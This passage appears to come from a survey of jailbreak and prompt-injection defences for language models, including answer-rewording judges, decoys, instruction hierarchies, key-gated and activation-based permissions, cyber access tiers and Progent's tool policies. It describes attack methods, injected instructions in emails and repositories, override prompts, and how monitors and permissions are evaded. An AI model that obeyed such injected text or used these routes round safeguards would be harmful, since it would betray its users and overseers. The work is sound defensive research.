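Most of the protection seems to come from the idea of rewording answers to mislead the attacker, rather than from D-Judge's training. An untrained substitute, GPT-4.1-mini with a carefully optimised instruction, reduced average attack success across the five main attacks to 12.3 percent. D-Judge also worked well with Circuit Breaker, a method that changes a model internally to suppress harmful output. On Llama-3-8B, average attack success was 45.6 percent with neither defence, 17.0 percent with Circuit Breaker, 10.7 percent with D-Judge and 3.0 percent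 with both. This is a good sign for layering defences, since the two work by different mechanisms.

### Quality and delay

D-Judge preserves formats much better than Aligner. On IFEval, strict prompt-level accuracy, which Aligner halved, stayed at 0.77 with D-Judge, and the three other scores fell by only 0.01 each. D-Judge did worse on MT-Bench, where the average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34, only slightly above Aligner's 8.21. Gong and colleagues name GPT-4 as the main model for these tests in their paper, but GPT-4o on their conference poster.

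The MT-Bench losses were concentrated in prose. Writing scores fell from 9.65 to 8.25 and humanities scores from 9.95 to 8.65, while maths stayed at 6.80 and coding rose slightly. Gong and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench may underestimate quality because D-Judge changes how grading models respond. However, D-Judge's training targeted harmfulness scores rather than quality scores. A simpler explanation would also fit the pattern, which is that blunt commands make essays worse but have little effect on maths answers.

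The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word). On average it needs 1.5 rewrites to pass the meaning check in an ordinary conversation and 2.5 in a hostile one. For a 400-token answer, the added delay is:

- Ordinary conversation: 400 × 0.0054 × 1.5 ≈ 3.2 seconds
- Hostile conversation: 400 × 0.0054 × 2.5 = 5.4 seconds

These figures assume that each rewrite is as long as the original and that the attempts run one after another. They leave out the time to read the draft, run the entailment check and wait for a free processor. A developer could save time by generating several rewrites at once, but would use computing power on some that are never used.

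Users may notice the loss of streaming more. Chat assistants usually show an answer as the model writes it, so a user can start reading almost immediately. D-Judge needs the finished draft, and the meaning check needs the finished rewrite. If the main model writes 100 tokens per second, a 400-token draft takes four seconds, and in an ordinary conversation the user sees nothing for about 7.2 seconds. Checking one sentence at a time might restore some streaming, but a rewritten sentence can keep its own meaning and still lose a qualification from the sentence before it.

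### The harm stays in the answer

D-Judge does not remove harmful content from an answer. If GPT-4o gives dangerous instructions, a rewrite that passes the check should contain the same instructions in more forceful language. D-Judge helps only by leading the attacker's program to ask worse questions later. A person reading the answers can recognise a useful one without a judge, and Gong and colleagues did not test human attackers. They expect D-Judge to do little against prompts already perfected on another model, because such an attack needs no feedback from the defended model. Guard models and correctors could still stop some of those attacks.

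D-Judge rewords every answer, so its protection also has drawbacks for ordinary users. The rewriter has instructions to use direct commands and to remove warnings and words such as "may" and "might". The meaning check is supposed to reject a rewrite that loses information, but the download example shows that it can miss a change in certainty. That matters to someone who photographs a mushroom and is told "this is a chanterelle" instead of "this might be a chanterelle". Turning descriptions into commands is also worrying, because a neutral account of what some people do in a crisis could reach a distressed user as an instruction to do it. Neither MT-Bench nor IFEval tests for this.

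The rewording could interfere with other safeguards too. A guard model placed after D-Judge would receive text designed to look unsafe and would probably block more harmless answers. A developer who uses both should put the guard first.

Gong and colleagues also trained a version that makes answers sound less harmful. It reduced X-Teaming's success rate to 34.8 percent, which is weaker protection, but it would spare users the aggressive tone. However, a company that deployed it could score better on safety benchmarks without making its answers any safer. Such benchmarks are already fragile. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that changing only the wording of a judge's prompt shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. To get a reliable result, an outside evaluator would need the answers as they were before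 rewording.

### ProAct: a harmless decoy after a refusal

ProAct, first posted in October 2025, also misleads the attacker's judge, but with harmless text. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different group from SafeBehavior's, argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that ordinary refusals help an automated attacker by showing which prompts to abandon. Among PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter, 12 percent succeeded on the first step and 80 percent by the fourth, though repetition alone would explain some of that rise.

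ProAct first checks whether the main model has refused. If not, the user gets the answer unchanged. If so, a second model writes a decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak, typically a meaningless string of symbols presented as an encoded version of the requested instructions. The second model sees only a short summary of the request, which lowers the risk that it will write something harmful. A third model plays the attacker's judge and sends the decoy back for improvement until it looks convincing or the attempts run out.

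ProAct brought attack success below 5 percent in half of the 96 combinations of six models, four attacks and four sets of requests. Its results against X-Teaming varied widely. On HarmBench requests, success fell from 77 to 13 percent for GPT-4.1-mini but only from 100 to 52 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. ProAct can act only after something has detected the attack, so it has few opportunities when a model seldom refuses. This may also explain its modest result in the tests by Gong and colleagues, where it lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 58.3 to 42.4 percent. The success rate of Crescendo, which escalates gradually, fell only from 81.8 to 72.9 percent.

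A separate detector can also trigger the decoy. With AutoDefense as an output filter, X-Teaming succeeded in 8 to 26 percent of cases on GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the set of requests, and adding ProAct reduced this to between 0 and 2 percent. A convincing decoy may end the attack after the first attempt the filter catches, so the filter may not have to catch every attempt, as it normally would. This advantage again depends on the attacking program stopping when its judge reports success. Zhao and colleagues attribute 69 percent of successful defences on one set of requests to such early stops.

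ProAct disrupts ordinary users much less than D-Judge does. IFEval scores did not change, and ProAct added an average of 374 input tokens and 3.4 output tokens per harmless request. Zhao and colleagues chose to add decoys only after a refusal because decoys in every answer would confuse legitimate users. But IFEval consists of harmless instructions that models rarely refuse, so its scores are weak evidence of how ProAct affects people whose requests the model refuses by mistake. A programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process might normally get an unhelpful refusal and rephrase the question. With ProAct, the programmer could get a string of nonsense and an assurance that it contains the answer.

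### Deceiving attackers without deceiving users

Computer security has long used honeypots, decoy systems that waste intruders' time and reveal their methods. Honest employees have little reason to log in to a decoy, so honeypots seldom deceive the wrong person. A chat assistant, however, receives honest and hostile requests through the same text box and has to tell them apart.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, give suspected attackers vague, delayed or unusable replies and answer other requests normally. Four model agents stall the attacker, offer misleading suggestions, study the conversation and coordinate the response. The researchers report that the system reduced attack success by an average of 68.77 percent compared with existing defences. Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, instead add bait questions to draw out a user's intentions. Their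 system defended successfully in 98 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for GPT-4o alone, but the test contained no harmless requests, so it could not measure how often the system wrongly treats them as suspicious.

Deception also tends to work less well once attackers expect it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test of an AI agent built for penetration testing. The agent correctly identified honeypots, which are decoy computer systems, in 97 percent of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19 percent without them. The test did not cover chat answers, but ProAct's strings of symbols could have similarly recognisable features. A developer who relies on decoys therefore has a reason to keep quiet about them, which makes it harder to be open with users.

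ProAct's deception is easier to justify than D-Judge's because it gives the attacker nothing harmful and doesn't change most people's answers. ProAct would be better still if it sent decoys only after strong evidence of an automated attack, such as dozens of variations on the same request within a few minutes, and otherwise refused harmful requests in the ordinary way. This would weaken the protection somewhat, since decoys are most useful early in an attack, when the evidence is weakest. D-Judge could use the same trigger, which would spare ordinary users both the altered wording and the delay.

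## Permission levels for instructions and users: the instruction hierarchy, Permit and access tiers

Correctors and decoys depend on detecting harm in a piece of text, whereas permission control depends on where an instruction came from or who is asking. The term covers two easily confused rankings. One ranks the instructions in a conversation and determines which prevails when they conflict. The other ranks users and determines what knowledge or capability each may obtain.

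The homework helper ranks instructions when it puts the school's standing instruction to give only hints above a pupil's request for the solution. The school might also rank users by letting teachers see full solutions, so that the answer to the same request depends on who has logged in. Ranking users doesn't replace ranking instructions, because a helper that recognises teachers perfectly could still give a pupil the solution by following an instruction on a web page.

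### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full administrator rights. They proposed ranking the system message first, the user's messages second and text returned by tools last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If they conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

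The researchers made training examples of both cases. For instructions that fit, a model wrote a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the system message.

When instructions conflicted, the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message contains a request to list the main verbs in a text, and the text is an instruction to become a greeting bot. The correct answer lists the verbs in that instruction. For web browsing, the researchers treated every instruction on a page as a conflict and trained a second model to write injections that confused the first.

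The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a version trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63 percent, the largest gain among the main tests. Resistance improved by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack they had left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training the model on it.

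Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30 percent, but the ranking may not be the reason. According to the appendix, the jailbreak text went into the system message, which had the highest authority, so following the hierarchy would not have led the model to ignore it. The training may instead have made the model more likely to refuse text that looks like an attack. That would be consistent with the increase in false refusals on harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks and on innocent questions about the system message.

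### A conflict between the system and the user

OpenAI has since added a level for developers, who build products on its models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order as system, developer, user, tool, and define it with sets of acceptable replies. B₀ contains every possible reply, and Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the instructions at level i. Starting from the top level:

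Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the homework helper's system message tells it to help without giving away the answer. A pupil writes, "Solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0. Just give me the answer."

1. The system message reduces B₀ to B₁, the replies that don't reveal the solution.
2. The pupil's instruction allows only C₂, the replies that state x = −1.
3. B₁ and C₂ have no reply in common, so B₂ = B₁ and the pupil gets a hint.

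OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses the same equation and puts the rule in the developer's message. The preferred reply rewrites the equation as (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and asks which value of x makes the left side zero.

If the pupil had asked only for a reply in Spanish, the sets would overlap and the helper would give its hint in Spanish. But if the pupil asks for the answer and for Spanish in the same message, the formula discards both requests, because C₂ covers everything the user wants. A sensible assistant would still give the hint in Spanish. To apply the rule well, the assistant therefore has to split a message into individual instructions, which requires interpretation.

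### Training with an attacker

Guo and colleagues used this order to train GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and receives a reward for good ones. Each task pairs a simple high-ranked rule, such as "only answer yes or no", with a lower-ranked message written to make the model break it. A separate attacking model writes that message, tests it on the model in training and revises it, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. A short program checks whether the reply follows the rule.

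Using a program avoids a known weakness of model judges. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judge models often prefer an answer that follows the user over one that follows the system prompt. On examples taken from an earlier hierarchy benchmark, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used such a judge to assign rewards could train a model to put user instructions above the system prompt.

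Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Scores on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 84 to 95 percent, while scores on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86 percent. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, the score rose from 44 to 100 percent, although that set is fixed.

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models. Participants could refine their attempts, and there was usually a shared bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each reply for violations, reduced this to 7.1 percent.

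The training made the model somewhat worse in ordinary use. Its win rate in chat comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71 to 66 percent, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. To discourage false refusals, the researchers had included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Without these examples, the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

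*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no earlier published method trained models on more than three or four levels. It proposes five, with larger penalties for more serious violations.

### How reliably current models keep the order

The broadest recent comparison is *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. In some conflicts the user asks the model to break a system rule, and in others a tool returns text with instructions that would interfere with the user's task. The table shows how often, in percent, selected models obeyed the higher-ranked instruction.

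| Model | System over user | User over tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

The best models followed the instruction hierarchy almost every time, but scores varied very widely between models. A developer can't infer one column from the other, as Grok's results show. The scenarios are fixed, so even Opus 4.6's perfect score doesn't show how it would handle adaptive attacks. The benchmark dates from July 2026 and doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship.

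Resistance also depends on what the injected text asks for. On average, models resisted 86.8 percent of attempts to make them disclose another customer's support ticket, but only 45.9 percent of attempts to change the language of the reply. This is mildly reassuring, since a reply in the wrong language usually does less harm than a leaked ticket. However, models resisted only 45.4 percent of attempts to make them misreport what a tool had returned. A user who asks for a summary of product reviews could be badly misled even if the model takes no forbidden action.

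Firmer wording in the system message often helped. With no warning about tool text, average compliance was 63.4 percent, and a detailed warning raised it to 76.2 percent. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, but Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2 percent. Models obeyed system messages that banned all tool calls in only 53.2 percent of cases. Ordinary software can enforce such a ban by refusing to run the call, as the tool permission rules in the next section do.

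Some models even tend to follow the lower-ranked instruction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over format, wording and style. Some tended to follow the system message, some tended to follow the user, and in others the position of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and the researchers could tell from its internal activations which instruction it would follow. By altering those activations, they raised compliance with the system message from 13.2 to 53.0 percent. That experiment covered only one model and four conflicts, but it shows that a developer can influence which instruction a model follows by altering its activations as well as its prompt.

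### SudoLM: a secret key for restricted knowledge

Ranking users needs a different kind of control, because two people may send the same request. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give restricted knowledge only when its system prompt contains a secret key. The name refers to "sudo", a command that gives a computer user administrator rights.

The key is a string of ten random tokens. Training uses direct preference optimisation, as in D-Judge's second stage. For questions about restricted knowledge, the preferred response is a full answer and the rejected one a refusal when the key is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The model is trained to answer other questions normally with or without the key. In effect, the researchers install a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, and give the trigger only to authorised users.

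The first test restricted medical knowledge. Three Llama models correctly chose whether to answer or refuse in at least 99.7 percent of cases. General ability fell slightly, with Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test dropping from 65.2 to 63.9 percent.

The second test used a set of invented authors and restricted facts about a tenth of them. The three models were 94.8 to 98.1 percent accurate, but a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 90.9 percent. That baseline suggests that the test asked each of 400 protected questions twice, once with the key and once without. If so, the published precision and recall imply that the models answered roughly 5, 43 and 69 of the 400 without the key, so the worst would have leaked about one protected answer in six.

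Liu and colleagues also tried 30 random wrong keys and report that the models refused every time. This is an easy test, because nobody would guess ten random tokens. The experiments did not include a jailbreak that obtains the knowledge without a key, which is a more realistic threat. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked key could unlock the restricted knowledge and that the design has only two levels. The key is fixed during training, so replacing a leaked one would presumably mean retraining the model.

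### PERMIT: changing activations to suit the user's level

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem with more than two access levels. It restricts what a model may repeat from a document it is given, rather than knowledge the model learned in training, as SudoLM does. For example, a hospital assistant might read a full patient record but tell an accountant less than it tells a doctor.

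The researchers used MedicalSys, a collection of about 16,000 hospital documents for four roles: medical staff, accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. They gave each role four levels and specified which data fields each level may see. A permission state combines these attributes, and the surrounding software must supply the right one for each user.

In a printed example, a user asks for a patient's name, sex, age, identity number, telephone number and address. At level 1, the model says only that the visit was related to health. Level 2 adds the patient's age, sex and symptoms, and level 3 adds her name. At level 4, the model also gives the telephone number and address. But it leaves out the identity number and reports a suspected growth as a diagnosis, so the right permission level does not ensure a complete or accurate answer.

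#### How the intervention works

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which later layers use to choose the next word. To find out how permissions affect hidden states, Sun and colleagues gave a model the same question and record with and without a prompt stating the user's access level, then subtracted one hidden state from the other.

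Different permissions shifted the hidden state in distinguishable ways, and stronger permissions produced larger shifts in similar directions. Each hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, but 13 directions accounted for 80 percent of the variation and 162 for 95 percent.

PERMIT therefore changes the hidden state h only within a small space of 32 directions. For permission state k, the main version calculates:

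1. z = R h
2. z̃ = Wₖ z + bₖ
3. h′ = h + α Rᵀ(z̃ − z)

The matrix R measures h along the 32 directions, which all permission states share. Each permission state has its own Wₖ and bₖ, which turn those measurements into new ones. Rᵀ converts the difference between the new and old measurements back into a full-length change, and α sets the strength of that change. The later layers then use h′ instead of h.

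As an invented example, suppose there are only two directions, z is (4, 1), and an accountant's Wₖ and bₖ turn it into (0, 1). The difference is (−4, 0). With α = 0.5, the setting in the main tests, PERMIT moves the hidden state by −2 along the first direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Real directions need not have a clear meaning such as "telephone number".

This is the offset version. A gated version instead multiplies each number in z by a value between 0 and 1, calculated from Wₖ, bₖ and z, so it can weaken a signal but not add one.

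Training adjusts R, Wₖ and bₖ so that the model's answers match examples written for each permission state, and leaves the main model unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, R contains 131,072 numbers and each permission state adds 1,056. To serve a different user, the software swaps Wₖ and bₖ.

#### Leakage and usefulness

Sun and colleagues compared PERMIT with three alternatives: no permission rules, rules stated in the system prompt, and ControlNet, an earlier method that also changes activations. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the facts in an answer match those the user is allowed to see. The leakage rate is the percentage of answers containing something the user is not allowed to see.

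| Method | Llama F1 | Llama leakage | Llama seconds | Qwen F1 | Qwen leakage | Qwen seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.853 | 96.8 | 2.25 | 0.773 | 97.0 | 2.13 |
| Rules in prompt | 0.832 | 9.0 | 2.32 | 0.538 | 42.2 | 2.29 |
| ControlNet | 0.616 | 1.0 | 3.00 | 0.617 | 17.7 | 2.93 |
| PERMIT, offset | 0.828 | 0.0 | 2.33 | 0.804 | 2.5 | 2.43 |
| PERMIT, gated | 0.819 | 0.1 | 2.35 | 0.711 | 11.0 | 2.64 |

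The offset version leaked least on both models and took at most 0.3 seconds longer than running without rules. The paper's headline claimed F1 gain of more than 18 percent is over ControlNet, which the researchers had set up to steer the model towards refusals or safe answers. Such a method will do badly when a user is entitled to part of a record. Stating the rules in the prompt is a tougher comparison. On Llama, this method gave equally useful answers, so PERMIT's only advantage was to remove the remaining 9 percent of leaks. On Qwen, PERMIT was far better on both usefulness and leakage.

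Sun and colleagues found that weak interventions left noticeable leaks, while strengths above 0.5 sharply reduced answer quality because they suppressed permitted information too. Applying PERMIT at three layers instead of one raised Llama's F1 to 0.845 with no leaks, but using more than three made results worse.

Sun and colleagues also tested prompts that told the model to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator. On Llama, leakage was 14.0 percent with rules in the prompt, 7.8 percent with ControlNet and 1.0 percent with PERMIT's offset version. PERMIT's design gives it an advantage here, because software sets the permission state and the user can't change it by typing. But these attacks were not adaptive, and the researchers do not claim a formal guarantee.

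The true leakage could also be higher than the table shows, because the leakage measure counts an answer as a leak only if it contains text matching a forbidden field. If the record gives a patient's age as 35 and the model says "in her mid-thirties", the measure would probably miss it.

Sun and colleagues cite SudoLM as an example of control that is too coarse for several roles and levels, but they did not test it. SudoLM and PERMIT protect different things, so their scores are not comparable. PERMIT has clear practical advantages because it supports many levels, needs no secret key in the prompt and leaves the main model unchanged. As with safe-completion training, however, customers who rent a model normally can't use PERMIT, because it needs access to the model's activations.

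When a record has labelled fields, it is safer for the hospital's software to delete the telephone number before the model reads the record, because the model then can't repeat it. Sun and colleagues argue that such filtering can miss sensitive information that a model infers or pieces together from what remains. This is a good reason to use PERMIT on free text, such as a doctor's notes, but it doesn't justify showing the model a labelled identity number that the task doesn't require.

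### Access tiers for verified users

Companies also rank users by giving them different models or safeguards. OpenAI's main example is its cybersecurity programme. Someone testing a bank's defences and someone robbing the bank may ask for the same working exploit, so the company often can't tell from the request alone who should get it.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers. The programme now governs access to OpenAI Daybreak, a wider set of security products. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes the two current tiers: Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red, which also covers offensive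 tasks.

According to OpenAI's overview of Daybreak, Red adds access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialist model, for approved organisations, which can apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber. They also get fewer refusals from some general models, including GPT-6 Astra, for work such as authorised penetration testing and developing exploits. Other Astra users keep the standard safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development after finding significant advances in the model's coding and cybersecurity abilities.

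The eligibility criteria in OpenAI's access guide include identity and trust checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. According to an earlier version of the overview, the programme covers only systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* adds that both tiers involve continuous monitoring and binding agreements, and that hardware security keys became mandatory on 1 September 2026.

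The standard safeguards stay on by default even for approved users, in keeping with the principle of least privilege. In OpenAI's coding app, the user has to turn on reduced refusals for a request. In its programming interface, the standard safeguards apply to any request to GPT-6.1 Terra that leaves out the relevant setting.

The published figures are more informative about refusals than about vetting mistakes. In one test of cyber requests, it-daily reports, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent with standard safeguards and about 2 percent through Daybreak Blue, while the older specialist model GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3 percent. Blue made almost no difference on these requests, which is reasonable if they were mostly offensive but a poor result if many were defensive. Answer rates don't measure how many unsuitable applicants OpenAI approved or how many suitable ones it turned away. Approved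 users can still run into blocks, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* help collection includes troubleshooting for safety messages that appear after approval.

### Where permission levels fail

Training a model to rank instructions makes it more likely to follow that ranking but does not guarantee it. In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues froze their improved version of GPT-5-Mini and trained an attacking model against it. Attack success started low and rose gradually as the attacker learned. The monitor slowed the rise but did not stop it. Developers should therefore expect a determined attacker to find some wording that works. SudoLM and PERMIT rank users instead of instructions, but they also rely on learned behaviour.

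Access tiers are tied to accounts, so anyone who steals an account gets its tier, including the option to turn on reduced refusals. Hardware keys make it much harder to log in with a stolen password, but they don't prevent misuse by the approved user or by malware on that user's computer. Monitoring may catch such misuse, though Red customers legitimately do many things that would look alarming on an ordinary account.

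The two rankings can also fail together. Suppose an approved penetration tester asks an agent to examine a client's code, which contains a hidden instruction to attack another company. The tester's tier makes the model more likely to write the exploit but doesn't help it recognise that the instruction came from someone else. A reliable instruction hierarchy therefore matters most for users with the most permissive access.

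Finally, verification excludes people with good reasons to ask. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may discover an attack late at night and need to know whether a flaw is exploitable. Without approval, the volunteer gets the same refusals as an anonymous attacker. Faster checks or a broader defensive tier would help, but OpenAI would then have less evidence about each applicant and would probably approve more attackers by mistake.

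## Permission levels for an agent's tools: Progent and the approval of exceptions

Ordinary software can check each tool call before it runs, which limits what an agent can do once injected text has misled it. An instruction ranking doesn't set that limit.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

In the picnic example, the attacker can't send mail from the user's account, but the email assistant that reads the hidden instruction can. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into misusing its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation. It recommends deciding whether to allow each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start.

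Broad permissions are common because they are easy to set up. Sharma and Grossman (2026) point out in *AC4A* that a user who wants an agent to add one event typically has to give it access to the whole calendar. An agent asked to find room for a meeting might then delete other events, even with no attacker involved.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores code in repositories. One common kind of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository the user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. In a reported attack, text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the public repository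 would have prevented this.

Developers often write restrictions into a file of instructions that the agent reads, but this is a weak substitute for enforcing them in software. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research in which 84 to 96 percent of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the surrounding software, so the model received them only as advice.

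### How Progent checks a call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker applies a list of rules, called a policy. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Arguments are the values that the agent passes to the tool, such as an email's recipient. A condition can require an argument to equal an exact value, appear in a list, fall below a numerical limit or match a text pattern.

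When the agent proposes a call, the checker works through these steps:

1. Select the rules for that tool.
2. If a "forbid" rule matches the arguments, block the call.
3. Otherwise, if an "allow" rule matches, run the call unchanged.
4. If no rule matches, block the call.

By default, the agent receives an error message that gives the reason for the block and repeats the user's task, so it can try another way. A developer can instead configure the system to stop the agent or ask the user. The check uses no language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

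A language model writes the policy, because nobody could write one by hand for every request. At first it uses only the user's request and the list of tools, and Shi and colleagues assume that the request can be trusted. Some tasks need more permissions later. For example, if a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the agent has to open the email before anyone can tell which tools it needs.

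After a tool call, a model first decides whether the policy might need updating, without access to what the tool returned. If so, it drafts a new policy, this time with the returned text in view. Injected instructions could influence that draft, so Progent compares it with the old policy before using it. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

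A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. To find out which, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it looks for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. A draft that removes ten permissions and adds one is still an expansion.

Progent immediately applies changes that narrow a policy, but changes that widen it need approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the policy-writing model's output, which is a much stronger assurance than a trained model can offer. However, the solver can detect only that a policy has become wider, not whether the task justifies the change.

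An organisation can also set rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first, and a policy written for a particular task can't allow anything they forbid.

### An email assistant with two permitted recipients

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the morning's messages and email a summary to Maya and Tom. A simplified policy has two rules: the assistant may read the inbox, and it may send email if the recipient is Maya or Tom. One of the messages contains hidden instructions. The table shows how the checker handles four calls.

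| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| Read today's messages | Runs |
| Send "The picnic is on Sunday" to every contact | Blocked, because no rule allows those recipients |
| Send the summary to Maya | Runs |
| Send "The picnic is on Sunday" to Maya | Runs |

The block works even if the model fully follows the hidden text. But the rule allows the last call because Maya is a permitted recipient, and that call is also harmful, since the picnic is still on Saturday. An attacker could use the same gap to tell Maya to pay the picnic deposit into a different bank account, or to have the assistant copy a doctor's letter into its message to Tom.

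A further rule could forbid messages that contain account numbers, but no pattern can tell a true picnic date from a false one. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge the same limit for their system, which can ensure that an action is permitted but not that it is correct. Progent also doesn't check what the assistant tells its own user, because a chat reply is not a tool call.

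Suppose Tom sends a message asking the assistant to copy in Priya. The policy-writing model drafts a rule that adds her, the solver classifies it as an expansion, and the user gets a request for approval. If an attacker had sent a message asking to add a different address, the user would have received the same kind of request. Progent reduces the danger by making the change depend on the user's approval, but the user can still approve the wrong address.

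Narrowing permissions can also cause trouble. If injected text leads the model to conclude that Tom no longer needs the summary, Progent removes him as a recipient without requiring approval. The attacker has then stopped part of the work without misusing the account.

### What Progent stopped in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the material an agent reads during banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent.

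In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to imitate a careless user, which makes the low attack rates impressive. However, the solver's guarantee therefore played no part in the headline results, which show how well a language model can write rules for a given task. With other settings on AgentDojo, the first policy without later updates reduced attack success to 2.5 percent, and refusing every expansion gave a slightly lower rate than approving them all. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

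Most failures on Agent Security Bench involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Handwritten rules that used this knowledge blocked all the attacks.

Progent also reduced attack success against models that already resisted injections well, from 6.8 to 0.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8 to 0.3 percent with Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained against injections. These results support using tool rules in addition to training.

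*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argued that, in an earlier version of Progent, harmful text in a tool's output could lead the update step to relax the rules. The solver check addresses this criticism only if somebody refuses harmful expansions of the agent's permissions. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so a user would have few decisions to make. But AgentDojo's tasks are unusually predictable, as the next benchmark shows.

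### Five tiers for coding agents

A developer can also sort agents into a few fixed levels, which is less precise than Progent but easier to inspect. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes five, from least to most privileged:

| Tier | Intended work | File access | Can run shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploring and reviewing code | Read and search | No |
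| Scribe | Writing documents or scan reports | Read, and write in named folders | No |
| Operations | Managing versions and releases | Read and write | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system. The largest step in the table is from scribe to operations, because a shell can do most of what the other tools do and much more. A separate list of forbidden commands applies to every tier, including the orchestrator. It blocks techniques seen in past attacks, such as downloading a script and running it immediately.

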